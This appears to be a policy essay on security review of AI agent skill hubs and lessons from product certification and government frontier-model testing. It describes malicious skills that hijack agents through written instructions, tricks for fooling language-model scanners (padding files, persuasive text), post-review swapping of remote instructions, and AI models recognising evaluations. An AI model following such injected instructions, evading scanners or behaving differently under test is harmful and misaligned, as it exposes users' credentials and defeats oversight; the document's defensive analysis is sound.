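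In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub, the main hub for OpenClaw agents, and on 1 February it disclosed a coordinated campaign known as ClawHavoc. Within days, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their own download counts, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

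Better scanning did not end the problem. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents a detector that looks for sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or sending data to a server, and works out how they connect across all the files in a skill. One example in the paper poses as a troubleshooting tool and splits its attack across three files, none of which looks especially alarming by itself. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a "diagnostic bundle", a settings file adds the user's cloud password to the bundle, and a script uploads it to the attacker.

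The detector caught 92 of 100 known malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless ones. Wang and colleagues then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven hubs. It flagged 620, and the researchers read all of them and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 were in three hubs that already scanned their skills or said they did: 230 in ClawHub, 25 in Skills Directory and 7 in Skills.sh.

This figure counts bad products found among those already on offer, which Apple's and Google's totals do not. It is probably an underestimate, since the detector had missed 8% of the malicious skills in its own test. However, the hubs had not yet confirmed the findings when the researchers wrote their paper. Some of the 262 skills may also have carried a warning, because hubs often display a scanner's result without blocking the skill.

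### Why estimates of malicious skills differ

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from well under 1% to over 40%. Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted and what they divided it by. For example, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), who work for Snyk, a company that makes skill scanners, examined 3,984 skills. Their scanner found a critical issue in 534, and they confirmed 76 as malicious by hand. They didn't have time to check everything the scanner had flagged, so 76 is a minimum.

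Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, produced both one of the highest figures and one that readers could easily mistake for one of the lowest:

| Share | What it counts | Out of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.9% | Skills flagged by OpenClaw's scanner | 14,244 skills on ClawHub | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 13.4% | Skills in which Snyk's scanner found a critical issue | 3,984 skills | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
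| 1.9% | Skills confirmed as malicious by hand | The same 3,984 skills | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 0.27% | Skills confirmed as malicious by hand | 150,108 skills from seven hubs | Wang and colleagues |
| 0.52% | Cases still suspicious after a look at the surrounding project | 2,887 cases that two scanners had already flagged | Holzbauer and colleagues |

The 0.52% in the last row is 15 of 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged, not a share of all skills. Holzbauer and colleagues used an AI model to check whether each flagged skill fitted the software project it came from. A skill that runs database commands, for example, looks less suspicious inside a database project. They conclude that scanners greatly overestimate the danger.

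They are probably right about the direction, but the figure is uncertain. An attacker can build an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill. The analysis also left out ClawHub, where Wang and colleagues found most of their malicious skills, because its skills have no project on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare with. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all of them harmless, but that result is consistent with up to about 15% of the flagged projects being malicious.

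Duplicate skills can also change the totals. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed duplicates. Counting every copy better reflects how often users might encounter an attack, while counting each distinct skill once better reflects how many attacks a scanner has to recognise. Some studies also count skills that are careless rather than malicious, such as one that prints the user's password on the screen.

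The scanners disagree even when they check the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those had a flag from only one scanner. All five flagged just 33. A hub would block almost a third of these skills if it acted on a flag from any scanner, but only about one in 800 if it required all five to agree.

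### How well hub detectors work

Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which of them is right. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Public hubs use four of the six, and independent developers built the other two. Some only apply fixed rules, while others also ask a language model to judge the skill. These are some of the results:

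| Detector | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine, rules only | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| The same, with the Qwen3.6 model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector, with Qwen3.6 | 31.3% | 7.0% |
| skill-vetter, used by no hub, with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

ClawHub's own engine caught 66 of the 886 malicious skills. ClawHub also runs skillspector and a detector from Tencent, but both flag too many skills. On ClawHub, skillspector warned against installing 45.8% of the skills it analysed. Users who see that warning on nearly half of the skills will probably learn to ignore it.

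Skill-vetter had the best balance of errors, but even it would be hard to use for automatic blocking. If 0.27% of skills are malicious, as Wang and colleagues' count suggests, about 96% of its flags would be wrong. The test may also overstate how well the detectors work. Researchers wrote 643 of the 886 malicious skills themselves, following set patterns, and detectors tended to do worse on skills that real attackers had published.

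The verdicts also change from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran each detector that uses a language model three times on the same skills. On one collection taken from real hubs, Tencent's detector gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of the skills, and skillspector on 57%. The overall accuracy of Tencent's detector barely changed, so an average score would not reveal the inconsistency. An attacker whose skill is rejected could submit the same skill again, and it might pass.

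### Why written instructions get past scanners built for code

A conventional scanner looks for patterns in code, such as a command that copies a password file to an outside server. An attacker can begin the same theft with instructions in ordinary language. A skill called lost-bitcoin told Mac users to visit a web page, copy an installation script and paste it into their terminal. The harmful script was on the web page, so the skill contained no harmful command for a scanner to detect. The attacker could also have worded the request in many other ways, which makes it hard to catch by matching patterns.

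A rule that caught every such sentence would also catch many legitimate skills, since plenty of legitimate software needs something else installed first. Rules about sensitive data have the same problem. One detector blocked a harmless skill that makes phone calls for its user because the skill sent a secret key over the internet. The skill was sending the key to the company that had issued it, which is how people normally log in to such services. To tell this from theft, a reviewer has to know what the skill is for and who should receive the key.

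Language models are better at detecting malicious skills because they can read the instructions. In one set of malicious skills written mostly in plain language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with a language model. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in older methods. Of 19 skills that tried to hijack the agent through its instructions, ClawHub's ClawScan flagged 3 and VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, flagged none.

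Detectors that use a language model can fail in other ways. Yang and colleagues read the logs of the missed skills and found that these detectors had often detected the attack but still approved the skill. In 92 cases, skill-vetter detected malicious instructions but discounted them because the folder contained no code to carry them out, although the agent or the user would have done so. In another 39 cases, Cisco's scanner never sent the instructions to the language model because the file was too long. An attacker who knew about that limit could pad the file to exceed it. Malicious skills can also contain text meant to convince the scanner's language model that they are safe.

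Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the mistakes they had found. This reduced both types of error in most tests, so some of the failures are fairly easy to fix. But on a new set of 154 malicious skills, the improved version still missed an average of between 32 and 114, depending on the language model.

### Behaviour that changes after approval

Even a scanner that made no mistakes would examine a skill only as it was on the day of the scan. In June 2026 researchers at Air Security showed that a skill can become dangerous after it passes review. They submitted a skill to a community collection, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it, and the researchers then advertised it on Instagram. The skill told agents to consult a web page for documentation. The page was harmless during the review, but the researchers later replaced its contents with malicious instructions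 and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Every scanner they tried had cleared the skill, because the skill itself contained nothing malicious.

Many ordinary skills are open to the same attack. The researchers scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that someone could change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that regularly downloaded new instructions from the site. Whoever ran the site could have redirected the agents of all 1.5 million users without publishing a new skill.

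The danger can also come from a third party. A skill's script may use a software package without specifying the version, so the computer fetches the latest one each time. If an attacker later publishes a malicious version, the skill becomes dangerous even though its author has changed nothing. No earlier review could have caught the malicious code, because it did not yet exist.

Attackers can also exploit abandoned projects. Some hubs only link to a skill's files on GitHub, and if the owner changes their account name, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and publish different files at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed in this way, one of which had 2,032 downloads. Links break often. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,564 software-engineering skills in June 2026 and found that the projects behind 2,067 of them had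 already disappeared.

App stores have the same weakness, as Apple's 59,000 removals show. For example, in August 2020, after Apple had approved Fortnite, Epic used what it called a hotfix to let players pay it directly, against Apple's rules. Apple knew who Epic was. That didn't prevent the change, but Apple could ban the game from its store.

Hubs have less power to undo a mistake. In July 2026 a malicious skill on Skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected passwords and access keys from software developers. The platforms removed it within twelve hours of learning about it. But a skill is a folder of ordinary files, and copies remained on users' computers and on other sites that had reproduced it. The skill format provides no way to send those copies a withdrawal notice.

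### What runtime limits and verified publishers add

Since a review can't foresee every change, it helps to limit what a skill can do while it runs. The agent's software can keep a skill in a sandbox, give it access to only one folder, or block connections to any site the skill hasn't declared. These limits apply whether a malicious instruction was added before or after the review.

Hossain and colleagues tested skills in a sandbox and recorded what the agent did. Nearly all the confirmed attacks used a few powerful tools, mainly those for running commands, writing files, installing more skills and starting other agents. Read-only tools accounted for almost none. This suggests that a skill which only summarises documents should not be able to run commands. Reading can still do harm if the skill can also send what it reads over the internet.

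In one of the researchers' cases, a limit on the agent's permissions stopped an installation that warnings had not prevented. Two scanners had flagged a skill that claimed to check for updates, but the agent used it anyway. When the researchers asked a routine question about versions, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights. It could have succeeded on a computer that grants those rights without a password, as many automated software-building systems do.

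A skill that reorganises a company's files needs access to those files, so strict limits would make it useless. A skill's author can list the tools it needs, but Li and colleagues point out that the format doesn't require the agent's software to enforce the list. Anthropic's Claude Code takes the list into account, while the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. A user who trusts the list may therefore be protected in one program but not in another.

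Requiring every publisher to prove its identity and sign its skills would make it harder for attackers to imitate a popular skill or evade a ban by opening another account. This could have helped a great deal against ClawHavoc, where a single account uploaded 57% of the malicious skills. It would help less against an attacker who takes over an honest publisher's account, and not at all against a verified publisher who decides to upload malicious skills.

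Li and colleagues also suggest tying the user's approval to one exact version of a skill, so that any change to its files would require a new approval. That would stop an author from quietly replacing a harmless script, but it would not have stopped the Air Security attack, because the skill's files never changed. To prevent such an attack, a hub would have to ban outside instructions or require the skill to include its own copy of them, which would make the skill easier to review but slower to update.

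### What app review leaves out of an AI app

A typical chatbot app has the same structure as the Air Security skill. The store reviews a small program that sends the user's messages to a server and displays the replies. The model that generates the replies runs on the server, and the developer can replace or reconfigure it without changing the app on the phone. The app's signature remains valid, and nothing goes back to the store for review.

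App review can establish whether an AI app contains known malware, describes itself accurately or asks for the user's contacts without a good reason. A reviewer may also try a few questions and notice an obviously offensive answer. But Apple's account of its security review mentions no test of a model's capabilities, inclinations or safeguards, and no check on how well the developer protects the weights. Approval is therefore almost no evidence about the model's safety, even on the day it is granted.

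An app's model is easier to identify if it runs on the phone, because it can be part of the signed package. If it is, users have the same model the store's reviewers had, unless the app downloads a new one later. Reviewers would still have to test that model, and few app review checks were designed for this.

Skill hubs have a related gap because they review a skill without the model that will follow it. Li and colleagues note that different models respond differently to the same malicious skill. One agent may refuse an instruction to upload a password file while another obeys, and the user may switch from the first to the second after the hub has approved the skill.

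A store that wanted to review AI services properly would have to keep testing them after release, preferably through ordinary accounts so that developers couldn't prepare a special version for the testers. It could also require developers to report any change of model. Both would cost much more than reviewing a file once, but stores can already enforce such rules by removing apps whose developers break them.

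## The record of product certification

Aviation regulators usually take years to review one airliner design, while an app store can review a program in a day, but the longer reviews have come with better results. The rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen by more than 90% since the 1960s. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control explain part of that decline, and nobody knows exactly how much certification contributed. Aviation is still a useful example of what a certifier needs.

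### What makes certification work

Certifiers of an airliner start from requirements they can measure. The wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, without breaking, for at least three seconds. Passengers in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, using half the exits. Two inspectors who watch the same test will nearly always agree on whether the aircraft passed.

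Some requirements are too strict to test directly. A failure that would destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, test pilots would need to fly about three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate that. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. If an aircraft has two sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of how sensors fail, which they get from decades of maintenance records.

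Software doesn't wear out, so it has no such failure rate, and regulators instead look at how the manufacturer wrote it. For the most critical software, engineers must trace every line of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercised every decision in the code.

Certification also depends on the product staying largely the same after approval. A type certificate covers one design, and a manufacturer must return to the regulator before changing it significantly. Manufacturers have their own reasons to be careful, since a design fault can bring lawsuits and ground a whole fleet.

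Finally, investigators study crashes, and regulators change the rules. In 1996 fuel vapour exploded in a nearly empty tank on TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people. Safety standards then focused on keeping sparks out of fuel tanks. In 2008 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also required measures to make the vapour harder to ignite. The rule change took 12 years, which is tolerable when an aircraft type stays in service for 30.

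### Volkswagen and the predictable test

US emissions tests for cars were measurable and repeatable, which also made them easier to cheat. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds, so Volkswagen's software could recognise the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the full emissions controls on only during testing.

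Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported on three diesel cars driven on five routes in California. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both as Volkswagens, and Scientific American's *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* identified the worse one as a Jetta. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally met the standard, except on a mountain route, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

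Both Volkswagens passed in the California regulator's laboratory, emitting roughly half the limit or less. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions slightly because cold engines usually pollute more. The second Volkswagen also met the standard on parts of a 4,000-kilometre trip, when cruising at a steady speed on flat road. A short road test in easy driving conditions might therefore have missed the problem.

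Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they cautioned against generalising from three cars. The EPA did not issue a notice of violation for another 16 months, until September 2015. In the meantime, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and carried out a recall. It admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The power to refuse approval for new models helped bring about this admission, even though the review of earlier models had failed.

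The cars would have passed further laboratory tests too. Routine checks on cars already in use had found nothing, presumably because they relied on similar tests. An AI model that recognises evaluations creates the same difficulty, and its developer may never have intended it to recognise them.

### PIP and the announced visit

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants across Europe. EU law required a notified body to assess PIP's quality system and the implants' design, and the company hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The approved design used medical-grade silicone. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

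TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved material before the auditors came. The auditors checked whether the paperwork described a good factory, which it did. They never had the implants tested, and they didn't examine the business records, where they might have noticed that PIP was buying far too little of the approved silicone.

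Surgeons noticed that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. French regulators inspected the factory in March 2010, found the fraud and stopped sales. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women had received the implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

It was less clear whether the certifier had broken any rule. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem. Without those checks, an auditor is unlikely to see such evidence. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers at least once every five years, with tests on samples. This is an improvement, but a five-year interval would span several generations of AI models.

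### The 737 MAX and delegated checking

PIP's auditors knew too little because the company hid information from them. For the 737 MAX, the regulator had handed over much of the checking to Boeing.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and during development it let MCAS move the tail about four times as far in one go. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. By the arithmetic above, one ordinary sensor falls far short of a billion hours between failures. Boeing did not think MCAS needed to meet that standard, because it had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, so that it would not be catastrophic.

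On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. The FAA could never employ enough specialists to examine every part, and aviation became very safe while using delegation. On the MAX, the FAA eventually delegated most of the certification plans to Boeing, including work on MCAS. Key FAA engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the more powerful version of MCAS. A congressional investigation reported that in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

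Delegation was only one reason the FAA's review of the MAX fell short. The FAA certified the plane as a modification of the first 737, which it had approved in 1967, so it looked mainly at what was new. It was also deceived about how MCAS worked by two of Boeing's technical pilots, who misled the officials responsible for setting pilot training. Boeing admitted this in 2021.

To delegate safely, a regulator has to know which parts are dangerous enough to review itself, and Boeing knew this better than the regulator did on the MAX. AI reviewers are in a weaker position, because a frontier model's developer already has most of the tests and most of the knowledge about it. With the MAX, the feedback did at least work, since regulators grounded the plane until Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

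### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, and Boeing employed its own delegates. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) describes the usual argument for tolerating such conflicts, that an auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. But the argument fails if outsiders can't tell when an audit was bad, or if one client's fees matter more to the auditor than its reputation. A frontier AI evaluator has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt its business.

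The best evidence on whether changing the incentives helps comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the state regulator. The penalties for cheating were severe on paper, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

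In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 control plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings, paying 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

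Near the end of the second year, back-checkers visited plants in both groups. The readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, show what the auditors had been doing:

| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors in the control group reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of control readings falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%.

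Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. So the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

The effect on air and water pollution is a little less certain. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the control plants. A few extremely dirty control plants contributed to that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

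Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise when the payments started. Assigning auditors without back-checks might achieve much less, because a plant could still bribe the assigned auditor.

The obvious equivalent for AI is for a public body to assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and repeat a random sample of their tests. Refusing payment isn't enough, because an evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. I expect the back-checks would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, the auditors and the back-checkers used the same equipment on the same chimney. Two honest teams testing an AI model may get quite different results because one used a better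 scaffold, and paying them to agree could push both towards easy, standard tests.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on unfavorable reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. An honest report about an AI model will have less effect if nobody can act on it.

### Medical AI and the device before it

The FDA already reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they are sold. By September 2026 its list of these devices had reached 1,614, according to Mesko in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,230 were in radiology, where they do jobs such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans.

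About 96% of the devices, or 1,553, came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. That usually means the same intended use and either similar technology or evidence that the differences raise no new safety questions. The maker doesn't normally need a new clinical trial. Only 40 devices used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

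Clearing a product by comparing it with its predecessor avoids a lot of repeated work. But the predecessor may have been cleared by comparison with something older, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* criticises this route for passing gaps in evidence down the chain. Unnoticed losses in accuracy could also add up. If each new device were two percentage points less accurate than the last, five generations could lose ten points.

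Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled medical devices. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for factors such as medical specialty and type of company.

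That is some evidence that skipping clinical tests lets bad products through, but I don't think it is very strong, because companies that skip the tests may also cut corners elsewhere. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. It is hard to tell whether they are careless or just sell more units and look harder for faults.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), weakens the link further. It followed a largely overlapping set of 903 devices. Companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference was much smaller once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Devices whose study information was missing had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of those with a study, with a plausible range of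 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Whether the product included hardware mattered far more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine and 2.1% of standalone software.

Even the low overall recall rate is only partly reassuring, because some failures are harder to notice than an overheating scanner. When a hospital's patients or equipment change, an algorithm may gradually miss more tumours without anyone noticing. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that such a decline doesn't count as a reportable event in the FDA's database of adverse events.

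### Approving updates in advance

Most companies lock a medical AI model after clearance, but they can now ask regulators to approve a plan for future updates along with the product. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks companies to describe the intended changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their effects. Once FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

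*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, an AI product that helps diagnose a lung disease from scans, updated its model under such a plan. The new version had to reach the accuracy targets set for the original, on patients whose data the developers hadn't used in training. The company also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

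This is one of the more useful ideas that frontier AI could borrow. A developer could agree in advance which changes to its filters or tools need only a fixed set of tests and which need a new review. But this depends on knowing what the product is for. Fibresolve's job stayed the same, so the old targets still made sense, whereas a new frontier model may have abilities that nobody thought to set a target for.

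The FDA has not settled how to review the more general systems that frontier developers make either, though it has more experience of reviewing AI products than any other regulator. Mesko reports that, as of September 2026, it had authorised no device that uses generative AI. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* may not be a perfect guide, since the agency uses it to encourage companies to supply information that would help identify products based on language models in future. In a 2026 discussion paper, open for comment until 19 October, the FDA suggested assessing generative AI somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests first and then confirmation in clinical use.

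### Security certificates

Security review of ordinary software has a longer history. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and operating systems. The maker lists the threats the product should resist and the conditions under which people will use it. An accredited laboratory checks the product against that list, and a national authority issues the certificate.

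Certificates often state an assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean that the product is harder to attack. At level 1, the laboratory mostly checks that the product works as documented. At level 4, it also examines the design and some of the source code. Level 7 requires formal mathematical methods.

Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. The evaluation assumed that computers were well managed and that users would make at most casual attempts to break in. In 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP. Products certified at higher levels have failed too. In 2017 researchers showed that certain Infineon security chips, some certified at level 5 with extra requirements, generated weak encryption keys. An attacker could work out the secret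 key from the public one, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

A certificate covers a particular version of a product, so a customer who installs an urgent security fix may no longer be running the certified version. Keeping the certified version without the fix could leave that customer less secure.

### How far the comparison holds for frontier AI

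In some ways a frontier model is easier to certify than an aircraft. A laboratory can copy the exact weights and run the same test thousands of times, which is impossible with airliner crash tests. The developers are few, large and easy to find, more like Boeing than the anonymous publishers on a skill hub, and they will soon want approval for another model. Testers can also measure some dangerous abilities reasonably well, such as the ability to complete an attack on a mock network.

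Nobody has a way to get from such measurements to a claim about rare disasters. Aircraft engineers can multiply the failure rates of separate parts, but nobody has identified comparable parts in a neural network. Nor can anyone trace each weight to a written requirement. Redundancy also helps less, because if one copy of a model supervises another, the same jailbreak may work on both. AI systems also face attackers who look for new ways to make them fail, a problem that does not arise with metal fatigue.

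Accident reports help less when the product changes quickly. Many of the same types of aircraft were still flying twelve years after TWA 800, but an AI model that causes an accident today may be out of use before investigators finish their report. The lesson might still apply to its successors, but someone would have to test that. Liability is also less settled when several companies share responsibility for one product.

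A supporter of certification could fairly reply that aviation did not have these advantages at the start either, and that regulators would never have started if they had waited until they understood every way an aircraft could fail. The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, when engineers understood far less about why aircraft crashed. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 with official approval, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, and found that repeated flights had cracked the metal, which later standards took into account.

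I find this persuasive as an argument for starting, but the first certificates will give much less assurance than an aviation certificate does today. A certifier could now truthfully state that a particular version of a model was protected against theft in specified ways, or that a skilled team failed to break its safeguards in 200 hours. A certificate that called the model safe would have no better basis than the Comet's did. The Comet's makers and regulators could stop the flights and examine the wreckage, and the deaths were limited to people on two aircraft. Learning from accidents is a much worse plan for AI if the first serious accident could affect millions of people.

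## How governments have reviewed frontier models so far

No government has issued anything like a type certificate for a frontier model. The US and British testing centres examine models that developers choose to give them, and until 2026 their findings rarely had much visible effect on when models were released.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give NIST, the US standards agency, access to major new models for testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. They also did not cover other frontier companies.

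In November 2024 the US and British institutes released a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its launch in October. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's tests. Anthropic released the model anyway, which was reasonable because it had few dangerous abilities for the safeguards to block. In June 2026 the US government forced a far more capable model offline over a single narrow jailbreak, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models.

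### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build a benchmark and a framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA jointly led the work.

The benchmark is a classified set of tests that measures what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

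The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects a limited release to those partners before a broad one. An earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, roughly what the EU's code of practice recommends.

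This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer can decline to take part. If a developer does take part and the tests go badly, the order gives nobody the power to stop the launch. But Trump left in place the powers agencies already had under other laws, including export controls.

Developers have less choice about the designation than about granting access. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may not learn the results, which officials share only "as appropriate". But the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so if a company refused, the NSA would probably assess its model only after launch.

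The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was useful for making a biological weapon, or that deceived its users, could score below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service sees a general shift in US policy from AI safety towards security. It lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

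Another objection, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and because they don't depend on developers' money, they would avoid the conflict of interest that affected the auditors in Gujarat. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

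### The framework that officials did not publish

The White House said it finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but gave no details of the contents. The next day, it held staff-level meetings with companies to go over the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. These include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

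Officials have classified the benchmark and the threshold. The framework is unclassified, but they have kept it private (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

Test questions are worth keeping secret because a developer that knows them can train its model on them, which China's published standard almost encourages, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't apply to most of the review procedure. Publishing who decides, how long a review lasts, what happens after a bad result and how a company can object would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test. Keeping these rules secret mainly prevents outsiders from checking whether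 officials treat companies alike.

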